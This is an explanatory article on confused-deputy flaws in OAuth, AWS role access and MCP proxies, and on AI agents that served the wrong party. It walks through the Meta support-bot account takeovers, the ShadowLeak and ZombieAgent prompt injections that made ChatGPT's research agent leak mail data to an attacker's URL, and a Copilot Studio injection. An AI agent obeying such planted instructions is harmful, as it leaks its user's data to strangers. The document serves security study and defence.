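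The tokens never pass through Ana's browser. The code does, but someone who intercepts it cannot redeem it without the verifier. This protection is called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to stop if the authorization server does not advertise PKCE support. It also requires the authorization server to check that the return address exactly matches one the client registered, so that an attacker cannot have the code sent elsewhere.

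The state value protects against a forged connection. An attacker could start connecting their own account, keep the resulting code and get Ana's browser to deliver it to the vendor. A vendor that didn't check the state value would then link Ana's assistant to the attacker's account, and the assistant might file her firm's invoices there. To prevent this, the vendor rejects any reply whose state value differs from the one it stored for Ana's browser. Both the attack and the defence are similar to those for login CSRF.

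Once the accounts are connected, the vendor attaches the access token to every request to the MCP server and sends the refresh token only to the authorization server. The Model Context Protocol recommends short-lived access tokens to limit the damage from a leak, but a thief who gets into the vendor's token store may find the refresh tokens there too.

An assistant's permissions tend to grow with use, because a client can ask for more scopes later. If Ana's assistant may only read files and tries to change one, the server replies with an error that names the missing scope, and the vendor sends Ana back to approve it. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should request their existing scopes along with the new one, because a token with only the new scope would stop other tasks from working.

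### The AWS vendor that can enter many accounts

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) often give outside vendors access to their accounts, for example to monitor costs. They can do this with a role, a set of permissions in the customer's account that another party can temporarily assume. The role's permission policy lists what it allows, and its trust policy lists who may assume it. AWS recommends roles because the customer does not have to give the vendor a long-term key.

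AWS's *The confused deputy problem* explains how this can go wrong at a vendor called Example Corp. Suppose Ana's employer creates a role, names Example Corp in the trust policy and gives Example Corp the role's full name. Another customer then signs up and enters the same role name as if the role were its own. When Example Corp collects data for that customer, it asks AWS for access to the employer's role. AWS grants the request because the trust policy names Example Corp, and the other customer gets the employer's data.

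The attacker has to know the role's name, which is not hard to find. The security firm Praetorian's *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors* notes that account numbers and role names often appear in documentation, source code and screenshots. A vendor may also tell all its customers to use the same role name, so that an attacker needs only the account number.

As at Tymshare, one customer supplies a name and the deputy acts on it with its own permission. AWS can identify Example Corp as the caller, but not the customer it is acting for. NCC Group's *Demystifying AWS’ AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* (2019) says that the vendor needs a way to prove that it is assuming Bob's role for Bob and not for another customer, Carol.

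AWS's solution is an identifier called the external ID. Example Corp assigns 12345 to Ana's employer and 67890 to the other customer. The employer adds a condition to its trust policy that lets Example Corp assume the role only if the request includes 12345. In every request, Example Corp includes the ID of the customer it is working for. If the other customer enters the employer's role name, Example Corp sends 67890 with it and AWS refuses the request.

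This works even if the other customer knows the employer's ID, because Example Corp decides which ID to send. But Example Corp must generate the IDs, since a customer who could choose one might choose 12345. The IDs must also be unique. AWS warns in *SEC03-BP09 Share resources securely with a third party* (2023) that if a vendor reuses an ID, one customer might be able to see another's data.

The external ID is more like an Origin header than a capability. It indicates who caused each request, but the role name alone still grants nothing, and the vendor's permission still comes from elsewhere. Every AWS vendor has to write its own code for external IDs, whereas a few browser makers write the code that sets the Origin header.

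Praetorian tested 90 vendors in 2020 and found that 37% had not implemented the external ID correctly. Some let customers choose or edit it, and others protected it when a customer first connected an account but not when the customer later changed the settings. A further 15% displayed the ID as fixed, but their servers accepted an altered value. The vendors, which Praetorian did not name, ranged from startups to billion-dollar companies. The survey is too old to show how common these errors are today.

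Praetorian and AWS also disagree about whether the external ID should be secret. Praetorian advises vendors to protect it like a private key, whereas AWS says it is not meant to be secret and shows it to anyone with permission to view the role. AWS is right if the vendor's system works properly, because a customer gains nothing by knowing an ID they cannot make the vendor send. Secrecy helps when the vendor has made one of the mistakes that Praetorian found, since an attacker who can edit the ID still has to know which value to enter. AWS's guide tells customers not to use an ID that someone could guess, such as a company's name or phone number.

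Customers can also make mistakes, because they control the trust policy. If the policy omits the external ID condition, AWS accepts a request with any external ID or none. AWS therefore tells vendors to test each new role with and without the correct ID, and not to store the role's name until AWS rejects the request without the ID.

Evans's *Cloud Vendor Integrations Gone Wrong* describes a similar flaw at a much larger vendor, a confused deputy problem that Evans and Eric Johnson found in Microsoft Defender for Cloud in 2024. Defender checks the security of customers' cloud accounts, including accounts at AWS. Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Connections between clouds often use a different AWS call that does not accept an external ID, so the customer's policy has to check some other value that identifies the customer, such as the session name the vendor sets. Evans cautions that none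 of these values help if an attacker takes over the customer's account at the vendor, or the vendor's whole platform.

Amazon's own services can also be deputies. CloudTrail, which records activity in an AWS account, can write its logs to storage in a different account. If the storage's access policy lets CloudTrail write without conditions, a stranger who knows the storage's name can configure CloudTrail to write there. The owner can prevent this by allowing writes only when CloudTrail is acting for a particular account. AWS services report that account themselves, so the owner does not have to rely on an outside vendor to send the right value.

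### The MCP proxy with one client ID

Many online services do not support MCP, so other companies run proxies that connect agents to them. Suppose Ana's firm stores its contracts in one of these services, and she connects her assistant to it through a proxy. The assistant then needs OAuth approval from the proxy, and the proxy needs separate OAuth approval from the storage service.

The proxy may have only one client ID at the storage service and use it for every agent that connects. This can allow an attacker to get into Ana's account without her approval. According to the security guidance of the Model Context Protocol, the flaw requires four conditions:

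- The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the other service.
- The proxy lets new clients register automatically, and gives each its own ID.
- The other service stores a cookie in the user's browser after the first approval, so that it can skip the consent page next time.
- The proxy does not ask the user to approve each new client before sending the user to the other service.

When Ana connects her assistant, the storage service shows a consent screen for the proxy's access. She agrees, and the service stores a cookie in her browser. An attacker later registers a new client with the proxy, using a return address the attacker controls, and sends Ana a link that starts a connection for this client. If she follows it, the proxy sends her browser to the storage service, which recognises the cookie and the proxy's client ID and skips the consent screen. The proxy then sends an authorization code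 to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the proxy to reach Ana's contracts.

The storage service has correctly recorded that Ana trusts the proxy. It cannot record which of the proxy's clients she meant, because it receives the same ID for all of them. The proxy gave each client its own ID, so it can distinguish between them and is the right place for the missing check.

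The guidance requires the proxy to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and to check it before contacting the other service. For a new client, the proxy must show its own consent page with the client's name, the access it requests and the address that will receive the tokens. Cloudflare gives the same instruction to developers who use its software for building MCP servers. During the attack, Ana would now see a request from a client she had never heard of, and would have to approve it before anything reached the storage service.

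An attacker may try to get around the consent page, so the page needs protection against cross-site request forgery and must not load inside another site's page, where the attacker could disguise the approval button. If the proxy stores Ana's decision in a cookie, the cookie has to identify the client she approved. A cookie that records only that she consented would recreate the original flaw in the proxy.

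When the storage service sends Ana's browser back, the proxy checks a state value against one it stored earlier. It must store that value only after she approves the client. If it stored the value before showing the consent page, an attacker could skip the page and the check would still pass.

The page lets Ana refuse a malicious client, but she may still approve it by mistake if she doesn't notice that the name or address is wrong.

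### Audience checks and the ban on token passthrough

MCP forbids token passthrough, in which a proxy forwards the token it received from Ana's assistant to the storage service, even though this would be the simplest way to call the service. The proxy must accept only tokens that an authorization server issued for the proxy, and must use a separate token at the storage service. It can get that token through a second approval like the one above, or through token exchange, in which a server trades one token for another.

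The rule depends on a token's audience, the service for which an authorization server issued it. Without an audience, any service that receives a token from Ana's assistant could try it elsewhere. If she connects a currency converter that turns out to be malicious, and the token she uses there also works at the accounting company, the converter could read her accounts. The accounting company's server will reject the token if it lists the converter as its audience.

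The client has to specify the token's audience to the authorization server. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707), by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, defines a `resource` field for this purpose. When Ana's assistant connects to the accounts, it puts the MCP server's web address in this field, first when it sends her browser to the authorization server and again when it exchanges the code for a token. The authorization server can then issue a token for that address only. On each request, the MCP server checks that it is the token's intended recipient and returns an error if it is not.

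Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients must send a resource indicator whether or not the authorization server supports it. A server that doesn't may ignore the indicator and issue a token that works at several services. Under the protocol, resource indicators therefore bind tokens to their audience only where the authorization server supports them. The MCP server must still verify in some way that the token is meant for it, and reject any token it cannot verify.

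Passthrough would cause problems even if every company involved were honest. The storage service might treat a token as checked when the proxy had only forwarded it. Clients could avoid per-client request limits by taking their tokens directly to the storage service. The storage service's logs might also attribute requests to the wrong party, making an attack harder to investigate. According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, someone with a stolen token could also extract data through a proxy that forwards tokens unchecked.

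An audience check and an external ID both stop a valid permission from working in the wrong place. The external ID identifies the customer a vendor is acting for, while the audience identifies the service that should accept a token. Neither restricts what an authorized vendor can do when the customer and service are correct.

### What changed in the July 2026 revision

MCP's maintainers published a new version of the protocol on 28 July 2026. Resource indicators were already mandatory, a requirement that Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* traces to the June 2025 version. The new authorization rules mostly concern how clients and authorization servers identify each other, which is harder in MCP because one assistant may connect to many servers run by unrelated companies. Claude's directory alone listed over 950 MCP servers, according to Anthropic's post *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*.

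One change addresses the mix-up attack, in which a client sends an authorization code to the wrong authorization server. Suppose Ana's assistant connects to both the honest accounting company and a server run by an attacker. The attacker gets the assistant to start a connection with the attacker's authorization server, but sends Ana's browser to the accounting company's. She approves, and the accounting company returns a code. The assistant attributes the code to the attacker's server and sends it there to exchange it for a token. PKCE does not prevent this, because the assistant sends the verifier along with the code.

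Lauber's *Mix Up Attacks in MCP* lists two requirements for the attack, both common among MCP clients. The client works with several authorization servers, and it uses the same return address for all of them, so the address does not reveal which server sent a reply.

Under the new rules, authorization servers should include their own identifier, called the issuer, in the reply. The client records the expected issuer before it redirects the user, and checks that the issuer in the reply matches before it sends the code on. In the example, the assistant has recorded the attacker's identifier but receives the accounting company's, so it discards the reply.

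The protection is incomplete for now because authorization servers do not have to include the identifier. If it is missing, the client rejects the reply only if the server it expected has advertised that it always sends one. In a mix-up attack, the expected server belongs to the attacker, who can leave that out. So Ana is protected only if the accounting company includes its identifier. According to the Model Context Protocol text, a future version will probably make the identifier mandatory.

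The new version also changes how clients identify themselves. Under the old method, a client that had no relationship with an authorization server could register automatically and receive an ID, which is one of the conditions for the proxy flaw. The Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes deprecates this method in favour of Client ID Metadata Documents. Under the new method, the client's ID is a web address where the client publishes its name and permitted return addresses, and the authorization server reads that page when the client first connects. The old method still works for compatibility, and the maintainers' deprecation policy requires them to wait at least twelve months before removing a feature.

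An ID of this kind shows who controls a web address but not whether they are honest, since an attacker can publish a document too. The Model Context Protocol specifically requires proxies to get consent for each automatically registered client. It would make sense for proxies to do the same for clients that use a metadata document, because the storage service would still see only the proxy's ID. The documents also cannot prevent one program on a user's computer from impersonating another when both use a local return address. The underlying standard, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), is unfinished, and a new draft came out in July.

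Metadata documents also create a new confused deputy risk, because an authorization server that reads them has to fetch a web address supplied by a stranger. The stranger could supply the address of an administrative page inside the company's network, which the server can reach and the stranger cannot. By fetching that page, the server would become a confused deputy that misuses its position on the network. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends blocking requests to private addresses.

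The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires clients that still have credentials from an authorization server to record which issuer provided each credential and never use it with another. If an MCP server switches to a new authorization server, these clients must register again. Clients that use metadata documents can keep the same ID everywhere, because the ID is only an address and contains no secret.

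The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate describes several smaller changes. Desktop programs now declare their application type, because some authorization servers had assumed they were websites and rejected their local return addresses. The release candidate also explains how to request refresh tokens and how to combine old and new scopes.

A change outside the authorization rules can also expose one user's data to another. Earlier versions of MCP kept a session for each connection, but the new version does not. A server that needs to keep data between requests, such as the contents of a shopping cart, instead gives the model an identifier to include in later requests. If the server accepts the identifier alone, anyone who learns or guesses it can open another user's cart. The server must therefore also check who is calling, and the guidance recommends storing each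 cart under both its identifier and the user ID from the caller's token.

Authorization is optional in MCP, so these rules apply only to servers that implement it. In August 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap said that existing servers still relied on API keys that users had pasted in and on long-lived refresh tokens.

### What a valid token leaves out

The same roadmap notes that MCP authorization "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", but the caller is increasingly an agent whose user is not present. Some users may never see a consent page. With Anthropic's enterprise-managed auth feature, an administrator approves a connector once, and employees find it already connected when they first log in.

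The maintainers plan to standardise how agents identify themselves and pass narrower permissions to other agents. They also plan to finish the rules for DPoP, which has a client prove with each request that it holds a particular cryptographic key, so someone who copied only the token could not use it.

None of this would stop the stranger who emails Ana's assistant to get her invoices. The token's audience would be correct, and if Google required proof that the caller held a key, the vendor's proxy would provide it. OAuth limits which application may act and what kinds of action it may take, but it doesn't check why the application makes a given request.

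A service could ask for approval more often. The Model Context Protocol lets a server decide which scopes a request needs based on its contents, so a mail server could require a separate scope for messages to people outside the firm. The assistant's first attempt to forward an invoice to the stranger would then fail, and Ana would have to approve the new scope before a retry. But she also writes to customers, so she has probably approved that scope already, and the assistant's token would still include it when the stranger's email arrived.

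## Two hosted assistants that served the wrong person

In spring 2026, Meta's support assistant used Meta's own authority to reset passwords, which helped strangers take over Instagram accounts. A year earlier, the security firm Radware had found that an email from a stranger could make ChatGPT's deep research agent use the access a user had granted it to leak that user's mail. Neither attack required a stolen token. The attacks differ in whose authority the assistant misused, and researchers disagree about whether "confused deputy" describes both.

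### How strangers took over Instagram accounts

Before a company lets someone back into a locked account, it has to work out whether they own it. In December 2025 Meta announced an AI support assistant that would make account recovery "faster and simpler", according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*. Meta promoted the assistant again on Facebook and Instagram in March 2026, as Tangermann reported in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (2026).

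The takeovers needed little skill. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video released by pro-Iranian hackers, in which someone asks the assistant to link another person's account to a new email address. The assistant sends a one-time code to that address, and the code allows a password reset. The attacker also had to appear near the account owner's usual location. Engadget infers that Meta's system relied on location when deciding whom to help. Location is weak evidence of ownership, because a VPN can make a connection seem to come from another town.

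Meta gave its own explanation on 5 June in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. Users of the tool, which Meta calls High Touch Support, could ask it to email them a password reset link. The tool should have rejected any address that did not match the one on the account, but a bug in "a separate code path" caused it to send the link anyway. The letter mentions a link and the video shows a code, but either would let the recipient set a new password, and in both versions it went to an address the owner had never registered.

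The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give 17 April as the date of the breach and 31 May as the date Meta discovered it, 44 days later. Attackers may have known about the flaw for longer, since Engadget cites a 404 Media report that Telegram users had been discussing it since March. It became public over the last weekend in May, when hackers put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Hackers also took short usernames, which people buy and sell. Instructions for exploiting the flaw spread across several Telegram channels on 31 May. On 1 June Andy Stone, a Meta vice president, wrote that the company had resolved the problem.

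Meta told Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in the state. Meta describes this count as an upper bound, although *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, in the newsletter This Week in Security, reported it as a minimum. The count includes people whose password someone reset through the tool, who had not turned on two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains that some of these people may have recovered their own accounts.

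Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected the accounts that used it. Attackers could still trigger password resets on those accounts but could not log in afterwards, according to a correction Engadget published on 10 June. On accounts without it, intruders could read private messages, dates of birth and contact details. Meta wrote that it did not know what information, if any, the intruders had viewed.

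Meta disabled the tool on the day it found the flaw and cancelled every reset link the faulty code had produced. It also required a security check before anyone could use the affected accounts again. It promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool and began reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms. The Maine notice lists 19 June as the date of the message to affected users.

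### The check that Meta's tool left out

These takeovers used Meta's authority to change the password on any Instagram account, which the support tool could exercise and an ordinary user cannot. The attacker supplied a username and an email address, much as Tymshare's customer supplied the name of the billing file. Nothing established that the person who named the account was entitled to control it.

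Meta also wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". That is compatible with a confused deputy, since Tymshare's compiler also worked as intended, but it raises the question of how much the language model contributed to the failure. In *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* (2026), Willison thought that the case hardly qualified as prompt injection and that Meta had connected its support system to a chatbot that could skip the entire recovery process. The attackers could type their request into the chat, so they did not need to hide an instruction in a document.

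If Meta's explanation is right, persuasion had little to do with the failure, because an ordinary web form connected to the same faulty code would have sent the same links. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that support bots are as open to persuasion and trickery as human support staff, which may be true in general. A more suspicious model might have refused some of the requests, but conventional software should compare the two email addresses, because its answer doesn't depend on how a request is worded.

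Requiring a strict match would turn away people who have lost access to their old email address along with their account, and they are among the people who most need help. Meta would need other evidence that they own the account, and that evidence would have to be stronger than a familiar location.

### How an email could make ChatGPT leak a mailbox

Radware gave the name ShadowLeak to a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that OpenAI launched in February 2025. The flaw did not involve a faulty identity check. Deep Research spends 5 to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. A user can connect it to Gmail so it can use their mail as well as the web.

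Suppose Ana connects her mailbox to the agent and asks for a report on the day's messages about a new employee. A stranger has sent her an email containing text that the agent reads but she cannot see. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack in which this hidden text tells the agent to find the employee's name and home address in another message and put them in the URL of a page on the stranger's server. When the agent opens that URL, the server receives the employee's details. Ana does not have to open the stranger's email, and nothing on her screen reveals the leak.

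Ana had authorized the agent to read her mail for her own research, and the agent used that access for a stranger who had no right to see her mailbox. It sent the data to the stranger's server through its ordinary ability to open web pages, which required neither Ana's Google credential nor permission to send mail. A read-only token would therefore not have stopped the leak, and neither would a prompt asking for approval before each outgoing message. Google would have seen an authorized application reading mail.

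OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) later described such attacks as needing a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In this attack, the stranger's email was the source and the browser was the sink.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that passes such reports to companies. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware (2025) announced the flaw publicly on 18 September. Radware said its final version of the attack worked every time, while OpenAI later reported a 50% success rate for what appears to be the same email. A Radware spokesperson said the company had not seen anyone exploit the flaw in the wild, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak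 vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. ShadowLeak therefore has no known victims, unlike the Instagram takeovers.

### Why the user's security tools saw nothing

The leaked data travelled from OpenAI's servers to the stranger's server, so it never passed through Ana's laptop or her employer's network. Her employer might inspect outgoing web traffic, run monitoring software on her laptop and restrict her browser, but these tools can observe her connection to ChatGPT, not the leak.

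Radware contrasts ShadowLeak with two earlier attacks, AgentFlayer and EchoLeak, which other security firms had discovered. Those attacks leaked data when the user's own application displayed attacker-controlled content, such as an image. The request therefore came from the user's side, which left more for security tools to find. OpenAI also restricted which sites ChatGPT could load images from, but Radware found no comparable restriction on the pages that the deep research agent could open.

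The employer had one chance to intervene, because the hostile email had to reach Ana's mailbox. Radware suggests removing invisible text and suspicious formatting from emails before an agent reads them, but considers this much less effective against an agent that an attacker can manipulate. It prefers software that continuously compares an agent's actions with the user's original goal. Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in that advice. But a customer who cannot see a hosted agent's actions cannot monitor them without help from the agent's vendor.

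The same difficulty affects logging. David C advises organisations to record an agent's tool calls and investigate the ones that fail, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. Radware's first attempts did fail. But the vendor's servers produce a hosted agent's records, and the customer sees only what the vendor shares.

Reading the agent's answer is also an unreliable way to detect a leak. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built a test agent that automatically previewed web pages, and put hostile instructions in the pages' titles and descriptions. The user asked only for a summary. Checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful leaks, because the answer looked harmless while the data left in a separate request. The experiment used one small model and put the secrets directly in the text the model was reading, so the result does not show how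 often current products leak. It does explain why a normal-looking report would not have reassured Ana if she had known what to worry about.

### What OpenAI changed

The early protections stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*. In September 2025, Radware reported a second flaw, ZombieAgent, that got around them. OpenAI fixed the flaw in mid-December, and Radware (2026) announced it in January.

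Later that month, OpenAI described a more general check in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). A separate program crawls the public web, as a search engine does, and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts. An agent may open a page automatically only if the page's exact address is in this record. Otherwise, the system either tells the agent to look elsewhere or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

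The stranger's page would fail this check. The agent built the page's address from details in Ana's mail, so the crawler is very unlikely to have seen it. OpenAI considered allowing only well-known sites, but a trusted site can redirect a visitor to an untrusted one. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people might learn to click through them.

In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that the Safe Url mechanism covers searches and page visits in Deep Research. Safe Url detects when a request would send information from a conversation to a third party, then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the request.

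This is a better kind of fix than training the model to detect one more hostile email, because it can work even when the model follows the email's instructions. But OpenAI guarantees only that an agent will not quietly leak a user's data through a web address when it fetches a page. If Ana's assistant can also send mail, a stranger may try to get the data out that way, which a check on web addresses would not stop.

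### A later case at Microsoft

A flaw in Microsoft Copilot Studio, a service for building AI agents, resembles ShadowLeak. The security firm Capsule Security found that text entered in a SharePoint form could override an agent's instructions and make it send data, possibly including customer records, to an attacker's server (CSO Online, 15 April 2026).

The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-21520. Microsoft's entry, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), is dated 22 January and gives a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. An attacker did not need to log in to exploit the flaw. It affected only a service that Microsoft hosts, so the vendor had to fix it, as with ShadowLeak. According to SC Media's *After the identity fix*, Capsule called it highly unusual for a prompt injection in an agent platform to receive a CVE number.

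Microsoft classified the flaw as command injection, a category for software that fails to neutralise special characters or words in its input. The security engineer Nik Kale, who wrote the SC Media commentary, calls it a confused deputy problem. The two labels suggest different repairs. Command injection can usually be fixed reliably by making the software treat outside text strictly as data. A language model cannot do that reliably, so David C recommends limiting the damage a confused model can do.

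### Who counts as the requester

Kale's label would not apply to ShadowLeak under the formal definition in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. That definition requires a resource that the agent is allowed to use and the user is not, but Ana is allowed to read her own mailbox.

The framework puts ShadowLeak in a separate category, indirect prompt injection, which requires that an instruction from an unauthenticated source led to the action and that the action did not serve the user's task. Both conditions are met here, since a stranger wrote the instruction and Ana's research did not require sending an employee's home address to an unknown server.

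Meta's case fits the framework's permission test for a confused deputy, because the attacker had no right to reset the owner's password but Meta's tool could do it. But the definition also assumes that the system has authenticated the user. In the framework's salary example, the employer knows which employee is asking and can look up what that employee may see. Meta had not established who was asking, so on a strict reading the definition does not quite cover the Instagram takeovers either, although they are much closer to it than ShadowLeak is.

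Other researchers use the term more broadly. Lan and colleagues apply it when web content manipulates an agent into misusing its legitimate authority. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) applies it when an agent acts on a forged message from another agent with fewer permissions. Alan Karp's definition, in which a deputy uses its permissions on a resource that someone else designated, also seems to include ShadowLeak, because the stranger's email specified which information to take from the mailbox.

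Much of the disagreement is about who counts as the requester. Under the framework, the requester is the authenticated user who started the task. If it is instead whoever wrote the text that led to the action, ShadowLeak passes the same permission test as the Instagram takeovers, because the stranger could not read Ana's mailbox and the agent could. This wider definition is closer to Hardy's original concern, a program that mixes up the authority of different parties. It is also harder to enforce than the framework's definition, because a system can usually identify who is logged in but cannot reliably determine which sentence caused a model to act.

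Lan and colleagues also argue that a traditional confused deputy is unclear about which principal it is serving, whereas an agent is unclear about what its principal intended. The second description fits ShadowLeak fairly well. The agent was working for Ana throughout, and it treated the stranger's instructions as part of the job she had given it.

### What each definition implies for the remedy

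Under the framework's rule that an agent should act with the requesting user's permissions, Meta would have had to confirm that the requester owned the account and then allow changes only to that account. With reliable evidence of ownership, this would have prevented the takeovers. It would not have stopped ShadowLeak, because the agent in that case already had only Ana's permissions.

A different rule in the framework, on data isolation, would block ShadowLeak's request. When an agent sends information to a destination, the rule requires every source of that information to have permission to send data there, and Ana's mailbox had no permission to send data to the stranger's server. Applying the rule is difficult because it means tracking information through a language model. OpenAI's check on web addresses avoids this difficulty by testing only whether the address was already public.

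Those who use the broader definition propose a different remedy. In the SC Media commentary, Kale wants tools to check that the user asked for the action. Conventional software, not the model, would sign a record of the user's request and the operation it calls for, and a tool would refuse any call that did not match the record. For actions with serious consequences, Kale would also have the agent prepare a draft that a separate tool must confirm. How much this would have helped Ana depends on how precisely the record described the operation. Her research required the agent to open web pages, so a record that permitted browsing in general would have allowed the agent's request to the stranger's server.

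Lan and colleagues put more trust in network controls. In their tests, limiting the agent to approved sites and checking redirects worked considerably better than defences written into the prompt. Such a limit could have blocked the request to the stranger's server, whether or not the agent treated it as something Ana wanted.

Neither approach would have protected the Instagram accounts. The person in the chat had asked for the password reset, so a record of the request would have matched the action. Meta would still have had to find out who owned the account.

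## Who is the principal: Amazon v. Perplexity and tokens that name the agent

OAuth gives a service some control over which applications act for its users. Google knows which vendor runs Ana's mail assistant and can refuse that vendor's requests. Other agents work without such an arrangement. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose optional assistant can shop on websites for its user. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that an assistant of this kind acts as the user, through the same links, buttons and forms, so it works whether or not the site's operator agrees. Amazon objected and sued Perplexity in November 2025. The case raises the question of whether a customer's permission is enough for an agent to use her account, or whether the service must also agree.

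### What each side argues

In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive on 31 October, Amazon (2025) said it had noticed Comet's assistant in its store in early August and had asked Perplexity to follow Amazon's rule that AI agents identify themselves. Amazon said Perplexity had refused and had tried to hide the assistant by presenting Comet as Google Chrome. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it.

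Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*. Ana may log in to Amazon, compare prices and buy printer paper. She may also choose her own browser, and Amazon has no obvious right to object if the browser does some of the clicking. In court, Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address and card details at checkout. A company blog post, quoted in TipRanks' *Perplexity says will not be intimidated by Amazon*, went further and described software as becoming "an assistant, an employee, an agent". The comparison to an employee helps Amazon a little, because a shop that welcomes a customer can still turn away the customer's employee.

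Amazon argues that Ana controls her account but not Amazon's computers. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which take orders for a restaurant only if the restaurant agrees. It also says that agents inside password-protected accounts put customers at risk, and researchers had found security flaws in Comet. A shop that cannot tell an agent from a person cannot block a faulty agent or work out afterwards what it did. Amazon also has commercial reasons, because it offers its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and Perplexity accuses it of protecting its advertising.

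Amazon's main precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, decided in 2016 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Power ran a website that combined a person's social media accounts. With its users' permission, it sent promotions to their Facebook friends. Facebook told Power in writing to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched addresses and continued. The court held that the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own. It compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can refuse to let the borrower in, even if the friend has given permission to open the box.

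The Comet dispute is very similar. Amazon also sent a written demand and put up a barrier, and Perplexity also found a way around it.

### The rulings so far

On 9 March 2026, a federal district court in California ordered Perplexity to stop using Comet's assistant to shop on Amazon while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026). The court found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorization, as The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* reports. The order was due to start on 17 March, but the Ninth Circuit suspended it before it took effect while it considered Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

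On 4 August a three-judge panel cancelled the order. Amazon had sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond what it was authorized to do, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The panel decided that Amazon would probably fail to show the first of these, because Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers.

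That conclusion depends on how Comet works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the process from the opinion. Comet runs on the user's computer. If Ana asks it for printer paper, her browser requests the page from Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Her browser then sends the resulting request to Amazon. On the evidence before the panel, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

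The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the panel read this word to mean a person. It wrote that Comet's assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the person who accessed Amazon was the customer. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges worried about exposing ordinary customers to prosecution for using an agent. The panel also applied the principle that courts should read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

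Ana chose the errand, but Perplexity's servers worked out each step, so calling the assistant a tool does not fully settle who was using it. Stockopedia reported that at the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. The panel held only that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions does not by itself amount to entry.

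The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* but did not overrule it. As ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out, the panel decided who had accessed Amazon, not whether Perplexity had authorization. *Power Ventures* therefore still applies when a company does the accessing itself.

Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. It argued that the decision weakened website owners' power to set the terms on which AI agents enter their systems, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Comet, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

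The case is back in the district court, and no court has made a final ruling on Amazon's claims. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers behaved. The August decision depended on that behavior, so evidence that the servers contacted Amazon directly could revive the hacking claims.

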